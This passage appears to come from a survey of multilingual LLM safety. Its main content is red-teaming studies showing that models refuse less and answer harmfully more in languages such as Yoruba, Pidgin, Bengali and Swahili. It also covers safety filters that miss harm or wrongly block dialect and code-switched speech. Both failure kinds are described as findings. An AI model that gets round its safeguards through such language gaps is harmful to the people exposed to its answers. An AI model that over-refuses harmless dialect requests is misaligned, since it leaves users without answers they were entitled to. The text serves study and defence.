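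Six models answered all the prompts in the three languages. Two native speakers per language judged whether each answer was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether it showed the model had understood the prompt. The results come from a sample of 2,160 answers, or about 120 for each model in each language. Each cell in the table gives the percentages for English, Yoruba and Pidgin, in that order.

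| Model | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 55 / 67 | 13 / 6 / 12 | 98 / 92 / 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 1 / 37 | 18 / 41 / 23 | 50 / 72 / 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 0 / 36 | 16 / 31 / 31 | 74 / 31 / 68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 1 / 27 | 13 / 1 / 28 | 99 / 8 / 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 0 / 8 | 34 / 11 / 46 | 82 / 8 / 50 |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 0 / 4 | 60 / 25 / 48 | 68 / 28 / 52 |

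The paper's abstract gives refusal rates of up to 69% for English prompts and as low as 0% for Yoruba, but these figures come from different models. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 69% in English and still refused 55% in Yoruba. The three models that refused nothing in Yoruba refused between 5% and 38% in English. GPT-4o mini had the largest fall, from 47% to 1%.

The models' failure to understand prompts explains much of the pattern, but not all of it. Qwen3 understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts, and 1% of its answers were harmful. Llama 3.1 8B also understood 8%, and sometimes just repeated the prompt. GPT-4o mini understood 72% of the Yoruba prompts, refused almost none and gave harmful answers to 41%, up from 18% in English. The 41% figure has a margin of error of nearly nine points because it is based on about 120 answers, but the increase is far larger than chance would explain.

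Harmful answers were more common in Pidgin than in English for four of the six models, but in Yoruba for only two. A lower rate in Yoruba does not necessarily mean that a model was safer, because it may not have understood the prompts. Aya 101's rate fell from 60% in English to 25% in Yoruba, but the model understood just 28% of the Yoruba prompts, although its training included Yoruba.

The comprehension scores also have problems. They suggest that GPT-4o mini understood Yoruba better than English, which is hard to believe. Annotators needed evidence that a model had understood the prompt, and a short stock refusal provides none, so they probably marked many of GPT-4o mini's English refusals as failures to understand. Yet they must have counted nearly all of Gemini's English refusals as showing understanding, since its English score was 98%. The Yoruba scores are more reliable because five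 of the six models refused almost nothing in Yoruba.

The models had the most trouble with stereotypes about Nigerian groups, giving harmful answers to 44% of these prompts in Pidgin. They refused requests for harmful instructions most often, 52% of the time in both English and Pidgin, but still gave harmful answers to 27%. Safety training may focus more on obviously dangerous requests than on insults that depend on local knowledge.

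### Why better understanding can raise measured harm

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts in a language it barely knows. It understands 28 of them and answers 14 of those harmfully. The other 72 answers are irrelevant or garbled. The usual attack success rate is

14 / 100 = 14%

but the rate among the prompts that the model understood is

14 / 28 = 50%

The two rates are related by

overall rate = share understood × harmful share of those understood

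If a later version understands 90 of the 100 prompts and still answers half of those harmfully, its measured rate of harmful answers will rise from 14% to 45%, even though it is no more likely to comply with a harmful request it understands. To keep the rate at 14%, it would have to answer only about 16% of the understood prompts harmfully.

Improving a model's Yoruba could therefore make the model more dangerous to release, even if its safety training stays the same. The developer would not have learned of this risk from the old version's low score.

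Comparing Yoruba with Pidgin gives a rough check on this reasoning. Qwen3 understood 8% of the Yoruba prompts and 87% of the Pidgin ones, and its harmful answers rose from 1% to 28%. For Llama 3.3 70B, understanding rose from 31% in Yoruba to 68% in Pidgin, but harmful answers stayed at 31% because refusals rose from zero to 36%. Better understanding doesn't have to lead to more harmful answers if the model also learns to refuse. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts and answered only 6% harmfully. A better check would compare several versions of one model in the same language.

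The published figures are not enough to calculate how often these models gave harmful answers to prompts they understood, because they don't include how often a model both understood a prompt and answered it harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of Yoruba prompts but understood only 8%, so it must have answered some prompts harmfully without understanding them. One likely cause is that the model repeated an offensive prompt word for word.

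### Stereotypes in nine Asian countries

Outsiders may not know which stereotypes to test for. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, invited people from nine Asian countries to test AI models for such stereotypes. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology took part in person, and another 308 people from seven of the countries joined online.

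Participants chatted with four models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, in English and in a regional language such as Thai or Hindi. They had to behave like ordinary users, without trying to trick the models, and flag any answer that relied on a stereotype. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers flagged in person and 1,887 of the 3,104 flagged online, about 60% in each case.

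Flattering questions were particularly effective at eliciting biased answers. Models named a South Korean province as having the prettiest people, though they might have avoided naming one as having the ugliest. The Nigerian study also counted overly positive generalisations about a group as harmful.

Before the challenge, the experts discussed which biases mattered most in their countries. They started from a list based on BBQ, a well-known American test of bias, but the Indian group's top concern was caste, which was not on the list. The Vietnamese group was concerned about prejudice against young people, because older people there tend to receive more respect. A translated American test about prejudice against the old would miss this.

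The challenge was a good way to find examples of bias but a poor way to measure how common it is. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successful attempts and English for 30.6%, which IMDA takes as a sign of weaker safeguards outside English. But the number of failed attempts in each language is unknown. If participants made 70% of their attempts in regional languages, the models could have been as biased in English as in those languages. Participants may also have written more inventive prompts in the language they knew best.

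The scoring rules also affected the results. Eliciting a stereotype earned three points if it took one prompt and one point if it took three, so it's not surprising that 86.1% of the successes took a single prompt. Most participants were experts or volunteers with an interest in the subject, and they were looking for bias, so ordinary users would probably encounter it less often.

The next challenge tested AI applications for leaks of private data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries took part. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reports that the weaknesses were again more pronounced in regional languages than in English.

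### Formal, colloquial and regional speech in Indonesia

People rarely chat in the formal language of most test prompts, so *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on the same 500 prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian. It also used versions in three of Indonesia's regional languages, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, for models that supported them. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from the five models tested in both Javanese and Sundanese.

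| Model | Formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| SahabatAI | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 |
| Sailor2 | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 |

Eight of the ten models gave more unsafe answers to colloquial prompts, but the increase was never more than 6.2 points. One model showed no difference, and Sailor2 did better in colloquial Indonesian. Mustafa and Wu describe the rates in colloquial and regional speech as substantially higher. This is true of some models in Javanese and Sundanese, but not of colloquial Indonesian in general. GPT-4o drafted the colloquial prompts and native speakers edited them, so the wording may still be tidier than what people type.

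The regional results are also the least certain. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, and people checked its grades on only 200 prompts, all in formal or colloquial Indonesian. No similar check was reported for Javanese, Sundanese or Minangkabau. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers was highest in Minangkabau, at 19.2%, but many of those answers were in Indonesian.

About 40% of the 2,514 prompts in the full collection concern harms specific to Indonesia. The team wrote 321 of these by hand and used a language model to produce more, which speakers then checked. The team chose a less restricted model because GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 refused to write such sensitive prompts. An answer counts as unsafe if, for example, it presents a supernatural practice as scientific fact, insults a local religion or treats one version of a disputed historical event as settled.

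Even models made for the region gave unsafe answers on these subjects. SahabatAI, designed for Indonesian, did so for 25.2% of the local prompts in formal Indonesian and 54.5% of those in Sundanese.

Local definitions are more relevant than imported ones, but local people may disagree about them, especially when the government is a party to the dispute. The team expects models to refuse to advocate separatism, and several of its grading questions concern whether an answer could breach Indonesian law or government policy. A low unsafe rate may therefore partly mean that a model avoids political speech that would be legal elsewhere.

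The collection is also useful for training. After Azmi and colleagues fine-tuned Sailor2 on safe answers to formal Indonesian prompts, its unsafe answers fell from 201 to 35 out of 500 in formal Indonesian, and from 196 to 45 in Javanese, though none of the training examples were in Javanese.

### Disagreement between raters and countries

Native speakers do not always agree. In the joint exercise, four Korean reviewers often disagreed about the same answer, and one reviewer sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. The Farsi and Telugu results each depended on a single annotator. Anyanwu and colleagues did better, with two annotators per language and agreement (kappa) of at least 0.64, but a further review still changed 341 scores.

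Disagreement also occurs in high-resource languages. Mustafa and Wu report agreement of 0.63 for Bodo and 0.37 for English in the hate speech task that included Bodo.

It is hard to tell whether raters in different countries apply the same standard. In the joint exercise, a prompt about getting round copyright protection drew similar answers in English and French. The English rater thought the answer too vague to be useful, while the French rater thought it detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the differences between English and other languages to real differences in the answers. Up to a fifth may therefore have come from the raters, which matters when most languages are only slightly behind English.

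Laws also differ from place to place. The Canadian team translated its Cantonese prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is no longer under copyright in Canada, so a helpful answer broke no law there.

The mix of participants can also skew a result towards one country. AraSafe, an Arabic safety test, has prompts from 110 native speakers in eight countries, but Mustafa and Wu report that about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. In Singapore's in-person challenge, one appointed annotator per country graded the answers in the regional language. A strict Thai annotator and a lenient Korean one could make the models look more biased in Thai than in Korean, even if the answers were equally biased.

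Bilingual raters could reduce this problem by grading English and local-language answers to the same prompts without knowing which model wrote them. Raters in several countries could also grade a shared set of English answers, which would show how much their standards differ before anyone compares scores across languages.

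## Tests of safety filters and of wrongly blocked speech

Many chatbots have a safety filter, a separate classifier, in addition to the model's own safety training. If the filter flags the user's message or the model's answer, the user typically gets a stock message instead of the answer.

To the user, a blocked message looks much like a refusal, but the filter and the model have different training data and can fail in different languages. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful Tamil prompts on its own, and 85 get no answer once the developer adds a filter that flags 60. The filter has stopped only five prompts that the model would have answered. To measure this, the developer has to test the model alone, the filter alone, and the two together. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines what share of refusals should be attributed to a filter.

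It also compares how often filters block harmful and harmless prompts. Two filters that read only text blocked none of the 100 harmful prompts and none of the 200 harmless ones delivered through a channel other than text. In ordinary text, their block rates were 87 and 80 percentage points higher for harmful prompts than for everyday harmless ones. The differences shrank to 22 and 71 points when the harmless prompts were chosen to be hard to classify. A filter that can't read Tamil could similarly let everything through, or it could block everything because the text looks strange.

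### How the mix of messages changes a score

A filter's F1 score, which combines precision (how often its flags are right) with recall (how much of the harmful content it catches), also depends on what share of the messages are harmful. The table shows a hypothetical filter that flags 90% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones, first on a balanced test and then on traffic in which 2% of messages are harmful.

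| | Balanced test | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 500 | 20 |
| Harmless messages | 500 | 980 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Precision | 95% | 27% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

The filter distinguishes harmful from harmless messages equally well in both columns, but in ordinary traffic, nearly three-quarters of the messages it blocks are harmless.

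### RabakBench and the languages of Singapore

*RabakBench* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests safety filters in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The team, from Singapore's government technology agency and a local university, collected Singlish comments from online forums and had language models write more examples designed to fool existing filters. Three models labelled each item by majority vote. GPT-4o mini then translated the items into the other three languages, and each translation kept its original's label. Each language has 1,341 items, of which 76.6% are labelled unsafe.

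The table gives F1 as a percentage for seven of the filters at their default settings. The last row gives the calculated F1 for a filter that flags every item.

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 66.0 | 68.2 | 63.2 | 6.9 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.7 | 73.6 | 70.8 | 53.9 |
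| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.4 | 68.0 | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Flagging everything | 87 | 87 | 87 | 87 |

WildGuard, an open filter built for English, had the best Singlish F1 score in the table, at 78.89%, but scored only 2.32% in Tamil, which corresponds to catching about 12 of roughly 1,027 unsafe items. AWS's filter caught about three unsafe items in Chinese. Chua and colleagues give its Chinese score as 0.06% in their text, which Mustafa and Wu repeat, but as 0.59% in their results table. The larger figure is more plausible, because catching even one unsafe item would give an F1 of nearly 0.2%.

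AWS's documentation listed only English, French and Spanish as supported languages when the team ran the test in 2025, which explains the filter's score. A shortage of text can't be the reason, since Chinese is one of the best-resourced languages in the world. Still, someone who switched the filter on for a Chinese or Tamil chatbot without reading the documentation might not realize how poorly it works in those languages.

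Newer filters scored higher. Llama Guard 4 averaged 63.6 over the four languages, compared with 51.4 for Llama Guard 3, and most of the gain came from Tamil and Malay. Two filters that Chua and colleagues added later, Qwen3Guard 8B and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, averaged about 82, but the test setup favored both. gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy, and the team used the benchmark's own definitions of harm as that policy. For Qwen3Guard, the team treated the label "controversial" as "unsafe", which makes the filter stricter.

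Strictness pays on this test because so many of the items are unsafe. Flagging everything would give a precision of 0.766 and a recall of 1:

F1 = 2 × 0.766 × 1 / (0.766 + 1) = 0.87

Even the best filters score below this. A very low F1 on RabakBench is therefore good evidence that a filter misses harmful content, but a high F1 is only weak evidence that it leaves harmless content alone. For instance, Llama Guard 4 scored 13 points higher in Tamil than in Singlish, but it could be recognising harm better in Tamil or just flagging more content, harmful or not.

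The rankings are also less certain than they look. The team used the AWS, Azure, OpenAI and Llama Guard 3 filters, but not WildGuard, to find difficult examples, which may have given WildGuard an advantage. The published confidence intervals are only about a tenth of a point either way, but a realistic margin for 1,341 items would be two or three points. Neither problem could explain the gap between 2% and 74% on the same Tamil items.

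*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) makes a different criticism, that RabakBench mostly reflects how people talk to one another on forums rather than to a chatbot. A filter that misses a forum insult in Tamil might still catch a request for help with a crime, although Chua and colleagues rewrote some of the comments as requests.

### Harmless text that filters block

Some filters don't look for harmful content at all. They measure perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that jailbreaks often contain odd strings of characters. For a text of N tokens, each of which the model had given a probability p, the formula is

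perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds too unpredictable, as measured by whether its perplexity exceeds a threshold. Perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, and 500 if it gives each one 1/500. Ordinary Bengali is unpredictable to a model that has seen little of it, and a sentence that switches between several languages is more so. Mustafa and Wu report that perplexity filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless code-switched ones in CSRT, a study of code-switched attacks.

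These figures are an extreme case, because most commercial filters are trained to recognise harmful content. A developer could set a separate threshold for each language, but that would be difficult for code-switched text, which can combine languages in many ways.

Language models trained to follow instructions also make this mistake when they act as filters. In May 2024, *RTP-LX* had ten models rate toxic prompts and harmless completions in 28 languages. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, wrongly flagged up to 40% of the harmless completions, while the original Llama Guard flagged almost none. Llama Guard was not necessarily the better filter, since a filter that flags very little will rarely flag anything harmless. On the toxic prompts, its labels matched people's more often than any other model's, but it ranked almost last once the researchers corrected for chance agreement. A model that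 gives nearly everything the same label can get a high raw score when most items share that label.

For comparison, the researchers tested a simple list of toxic words as a filter. It blocked about 24% of the toxic prompts, from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai, and almost none of the harmless completions. Its block rate was about eight percentage points lower on prompts that native speakers had written to be offensive without swear words. The language models also had trouble with such content. They recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well, but often missed bias and subtle slights.

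### Dialect, spelling and local politics

Bengali speakers often type their language in Latin letters or mix it with English. *BanglaShield* (2026) tested the same filters on Bengali script, code-mixed text and romanized text. With Bengali script and code-mixed text, PolyGuard and IndicGuard reduced harmful answers from every model tested. They also blocked many prompts that were offensive but not labelled as harmful (counts are in the table).

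| Filter | Bengali script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.8% | 25.8% | 30.3% |
| PolyGuard | 62.1% | 56.4% | 28.7% |
| IndicGuard | 63.1% | 62.1% | 29.6% |

Whether a chatbot should answer a rude question is a matter of policy, so not all of these blocks are clear mistakes. PolyGuard and IndicGuard may have lower rates for romanized text because they interpret it less accurately, rather than because they apply a looser standard to it. Romanization also affected some general-purpose models. Command A+ classified 67.3% of prompts correctly in Bengali script but 41.9% in romanized form, while Gemma 4 31B fell only from 68.6% to 67.4%.

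A filter built for Bengali can also block too much. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) added its own filter to Claude and two Bengali models, and each of the three combinations refused 73.3% of the allowed prompts in dialectal or colloquial Bengali. They refused 43% to 47% of the allowed prompts with misspelt or otherwise noisy text.

Its results for code-mixed prompts show the trade-off. The systems that refused no allowed prompts had attack success rates of 75% to 100%. Those that cut the attack success rate to about 13% refused 33% to 40% of allowed prompts. Some of these percentages are rough because they come from only about 15 allowed prompts, but the increase in wrongly refused prompts is large enough to matter.

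Filters can make similar mistakes in a well-resourced language when the local context is different. *TWGuard* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a filter made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on prompts from Taiwan. In strict mode, the filter flagged 21 harmless prompts (3.9%), 18 of them about politics. One was a request for the model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine and what it meant for relations with China. The topic is sensitive in some Mandarin-speaking places but is ordinary political discussion in Taiwan. RabakBench would not have revealed this problem, because its team ignored Qwen3Guard's category for politically sensitive topics.

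Using one threshold for every language can also cause errors. Üstün and colleagues ran translations of the same English prompts through Perspective API, a Google toxicity filter, and found that it consistently rated them as more toxic in some languages than in others. Part of the difference may come from the test, which used the first halves of sentences. Word order differs between languages, so the first half of a Korean sentence may contain words that appear in the second half of the English one.

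### What a low harmful-output rate can hide

A perplexity filter could appear very successful if a developer counted only harmful answers. Suppose the 1,000 messages from the earlier example, 20 of them harmful, are all in Bengali. If the filter blocked all 20, the chatbot would give no harmful answers, and the developer would report an attack success rate of zero. But at a false positive rate (the share of harmless messages blocked) of 87.1%, the filter would also block about 854 of the 980 harmless messages, leaving only about 126 to be answered.

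Even a much lower false positive rate affects many people when harmful messages are rare. At Qwen3Guard's rate of 3.9%, a filter would block 38 of the 980 harmless messages, about twice the total number of harmful ones.

Wrongly blocking speech mostly harms people who have done nothing wrong, especially those who can't switch languages. Someone who writes colloquial Bengali about a medicine or a debt may get no answer, while a neighbour who can ask in English gets one. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that current methods can suppress legitimate dialect, code-switching and talk about identity. For example, a filter could block a question about how to report a slur because the question quotes it.

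Wrongly blocking a message harms the developer much less than the user, and the developer may not notice the mistake. A harmful answer can end up in the news, but a user who gets a stock refusal may just close the app. Developers could find these failures by having speakers of each language review a sample of blocked messages, while protecting users' privacy.

Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, only five measured false positives systematically, and seven ignored them altogether. One of those five, LinguaSafe, found that Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was more likely to be oversensitive. A test without harmless prompts would not have detected the oversensitivity.

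### What multilingual filters learn from

Many filters support few languages. *PL-Guard* (2025) lists eight for Llama Guard: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a filter for 17 languages, adding Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Korean, Polish and Swedish, among others. The 17 include no language native to sub-Saharan Africa, and neither Bengali nor Tamil.

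PolyGuard's training collection has 1.91 million samples, and about 77% of them (1.47 million) are machine translations of an English dataset. The rest come from real conversations with chatbots. The team made the translated part in three steps:

1. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o labelled the English samples, and a larger Llama model settled disagreements, tending to favour "harmful".
2. Two open translation models translated the samples into the other languages.
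3. Each translation received the same label as its English original.

Annotators checked 50 samples per language and rated the quality of the translations at 81 out of 100 on average. The majority label for a translation nearly always matched the majority label for the English original, with an agreement of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But agreement between individual annotators was only 0.46. The translations therefore seem to keep most of the harm in the originals, but people often disagreed about what was harmful. Copying the English labels into 16 languages also copies this uncertainty and any American or European assumptions behind the labels.

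The best of the three PolyGuard models scored an F1 of 87.1 at detecting harmful requests on the team's own benchmark, which also consists of translations, while Llama Guard 3 scored 68.0. To see what each kind of training data contributed, Kumar and colleagues trained versions of the same model on translations alone, on real conversations alone, and on both. The table's first two columns give average F1, and the last gives average recall on harmful samples.

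| Training data | Own translated benchmark | Other multilingual tests | Patronus AI collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Real conversations | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

On the outside tests, 430,000 real training samples were about as useful as 1.47 million translated ones. Translations had a large advantage only on the translated benchmark. A filter trained on translations can therefore score better on a translated test than on messages people write. However, only GPT-4o labelled the real conversations, so some of the difference on the team's own benchmark may come from the labelling.

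PolyGuard performed fairly well on code-switched text. Its F1 fell from 94.1 in English to 88.6 on the code-switched CSRT prompts, while another filter, MD Judge, fell from 91.2 to 50.0. Llama Guard 3 scored about 80 on both. On another test, PolyGuard did slightly better on code-switched text than on full translations, perhaps because some of the words were still in English.

### Labels from native speakers

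AfriHate, the hate speech dataset in 15 African languages, consists of text that people actually wrote. According to Mustafa and Wu, the researchers found its roughly 75,000 items partly by searching for keywords specific to each culture, and native speakers then labelled them. The dataset includes attacks tied to regional politics and to disability that an imported list of harms could miss.

Native data can still contain too little hate speech to measure precisely how much of it a filter catches. In some of AfriHate's languages, fewer than 200 items are hate speech. About 16% of the whole dataset is for testing, so a language with 200 such items would have around 32 in its test set. If a filter caught 70% of those, the margin of error would be about 16 points either way. A developer could not tell whether the filter catches about half of the hate speech in that language or most of it.

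AfriHate also consists of social media posts, so it is better suited to moderating those than to screening requests to a chatbot. A filter trained on it might detect an ethnic slur in Hausa but miss a polite request for help with fraud.

Results from the HASOC hate speech detection competition suggest that a filter can also work well in a language with very little text. The best system for Bodo had an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best English system.

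The organisers attribute this partly to the quality of the Bodo dataset, which is labelled more consistently than the English one. Inconsistent labels limit even a perfect system's score. Suppose 50 of 100 posts are hateful, but annotators mislabel five of the hateful posts as harmless and five of the harmless ones as hateful. A system that judged every post correctly would match 45 of the 50 "hateful" labels, miss five and wrongly flag five, for an F1 of 0.90. Differences in labelling could therefore easily account for a gap of four points.

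The Bodo posts were also the easiest on average, according to Mustafa and Wu. This explanation overlaps with the first, because people agree more readily about an obvious threat than about sarcasm. If the Bodo dataset contained mostly crude abuse, a high score would be evidence only that a system detects crude abuse well. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having equally trained annotators label the same posts in Bodo and English, then comparing systems on posts of similar difficulty.

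In either case, HASOC is a counterexample to the idea that less text always means worse filtering. It fits the AfroBench finding that small models trained on labelled data often beat general-purpose chatbots in African languages. It does not show that a general safety filter would work in Bodo, which is not among the languages listed for Llama Guard or PolyGuard.

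## Experiments on why safety training carries over poorly

A filter can work well in Bodo, which has very little text, so a shortage of text is unlikely to be the only reason that safety is weaker in some languages. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, and each predicts something different:

- If models see too little pretraining text in a language, more text should make them safer in it, and safety examples alone should do little.
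- If developers use too little safety data in the language, translated safety examples should close most of the gap.
- If models understand harmful requests but don't connect them to refusal, their internal activity should show signs of comprehension without the usual signs of refusal.
- If the tests are badly translated, the gap should shrink when the translations are good.

All four can be true at once, and most of the experiments bear on more than one.

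### Training on translated safety data

In 2024, *The Language Barrier* tested multilingual safety training as a remedy. The researchers machine-translated English safety examples into nine other languages and trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on a balanced mixture. The low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. The table shows what percentage of the answers relevant to the request were harmful.

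| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Fine-tuned on translated examples | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 |

Before safety training, the model was almost equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages. Fine-tuning created a gap by lowering the rate of harmful responses by 20 points in high-resource languages and about ten in low-resource ones. (The paper gives the first figure as 23, apparently calculated from the wrong starting rate.) Fine-tuning the model in a single low-resource language did not make it safer in any language.

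Reinforcement learning undid much of the progress. It relies on a reward model, which scores answers so that the main model can learn to give better ones. The reward model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, about the same as chance, so the main model could learn little from its scores in those languages.

The researchers conclude that the problem begins in pretraining, since each language had a similar share of the safety data. But they used the same translation system for the training examples, the test prompts and the models' answers. If that system translates Kamba badly, a model would learn little from the Kamba examples, however much Kamba was in its pretraining data.

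They also ran a more direct test, on a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pretraining. After the same fine-tuning, its rate of harmful answers in low-resource languages was 68.2%, down from 70.6%, which the paper presents as evidence that more text helps. But the rate in high-resource languages also fell by 2.4 points, from 57.4% to 55.0%, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. This experiment gives little support to the idea that more text would close the gap, though the extra pretraining may have included too little text in the low-resource languages.

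### The reward gap

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, looked for a measure of how strongly a model favours safe replies in each language. They took a harmful request with two ready-made replies, one safe (s) and one harmful (h), and calculated how probable the model considered each:

reward gap = (1/|s|) × log P(s) − (1/|h|) × log P(h)

P is the probability of the whole reply given the request, and |s| and |h| are the replies' lengths in tokens. Dividing by length matters because harmful replies tend to be longer, and every extra token makes a reply less probable.

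Suppose that a model gives each token of the safe English reply a probability of 0.50 and each token of the harmful one 0.10. The gap is

log 0.50 − log 0.10 = 1.61

If the probabilities in Bengali are 0.21 and 0.20, the gap between their natural logarithms is only 0.05. The model is still slightly more likely to give the safe reply, but it could easily give the other.

The team measured the gap on 100 requests in six languages, along with the attack success rate (ASR, in per cent).

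| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: gap | ASR | Gemma 2 9B: gap | ASR | Qwen2.5 7B: gap | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9 | 2.32 | 0 | 1.87 | 13 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22 | 0.69 | 9 | 1.81 | 9 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15 | 0.76 | 4 | 0.78 | 20 |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50 | 0.44 | 14 | 0.69 | 21 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55 | 0.42 | 24 | 0.14 | 69 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57 | 0.41 | 26 | 0.20 | 98 |

Within each model, languages with larger reward gaps tended to have lower attack success rates, with rank correlations between −0.89 and −1. However, the gap is not a reliable way to compare models. Gemma's gap in Chinese was less than half of Qwen's in English, yet Gemma's attack success rate in Chinese was lower than Qwen's in English.

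The reward gap measures the problem but doesn't identify its cause. The gap would be near zero for a model that couldn't read Bengali, because such a model would assign both replies about equally low probabilities. It would also be near zero for a model that read Bengali perfectly but had never learned to prefer refusals in it.

### Narrowing the gap

The practical value of the reward gap is as a target for training. Zhao and colleagues' method, also called MPO, works in four steps:

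1. Translate 100 English safety examples, each with a safe and a harmful reply, into each target language.
2. Calculate the original model's reward gap for each example in English.
3. Train the model so that its gap for the translated example moves towards the English one.
4. Penalise any change in how the model represents the English text internally, so that it doesn't lose ability in English.

The penalty in the third step is

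(β × target-language gap − English gap)²

where β is a scaling factor. If β is 1, the Bengali gap of 0.05 in the example above gives a penalty of (0.05 − 1.61)², or about 2.4. Once training has raised the gap to 1.2, the penalty is less than 0.2.

The table compares MPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Both methods used the same translated examples. The figures are attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail, the benchmark by Deng and colleagues.

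| Version | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.6 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 16.8 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| DPO | 6.4 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

DPO more than halved the rate in Bengali but hardly changed it in Swahili. This partly contradicts *The Language Barrier*, since ordinary training on translated data worked in one low-resource language. The results may differ because the later experiment started from a newer model that already had safety training. MPO worked in both languages. It also beat the other methods with each of the three translation systems the team used to prepare the data, so noisy translations seem to harm it less.

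When Zhao and colleagues used the Bengali gap as the target instead of the English one, the average attack success rate rose from 31.9% to 58.2%. With the Swahili gap, it rose to 44.5%. Because the examples were the same, much of the benefit evidently comes from behavior the model had already learned in English. This suggests that a shortage of safety data in the language is not the whole problem.

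The gains are smaller in Gemma 2 9B, which was safer to begin with. MPO lowered its attack success rate from 20.3% to 16.5% in Bengali and from 14.6% to 7.9% in Swahili. The team counted an attack as failed only if the model gave a meaningful refusal, so an irrelevant answer would count as a success, as in *Minionese*. Some of the improvement may therefore come from garbled replies turning into clear refusals.

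### Harm that doesn't trigger refusal

Other researchers have looked for the reason safety training carries over poorly in models' internal representations. A language model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, and these numbers differ consistently between English requests it refuses and those it answers. This difference is sometimes called the refusal signal.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* measured how much of the English signal appears when the same models read harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. To create the dataset, LoDNA, native speakers corrected machine translations of prompts from an English safety test, then wrote a second version of each prompt to fit local culture. The table shows the percentage of the English signal that remained at a middle layer of each model, first for literal and then for localised prompts. A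 negative figure means the difference between harmful and harmless prompts pointed away from the English signal.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1 / 1.9 | −0.6 / −2.9 | −7.4 / −7.7 | 3.7 / 2.4 |
| Llama | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | 5.8 / 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2 / 0.5 | 1.0 / −2.2 | −1.1 / −2.3 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

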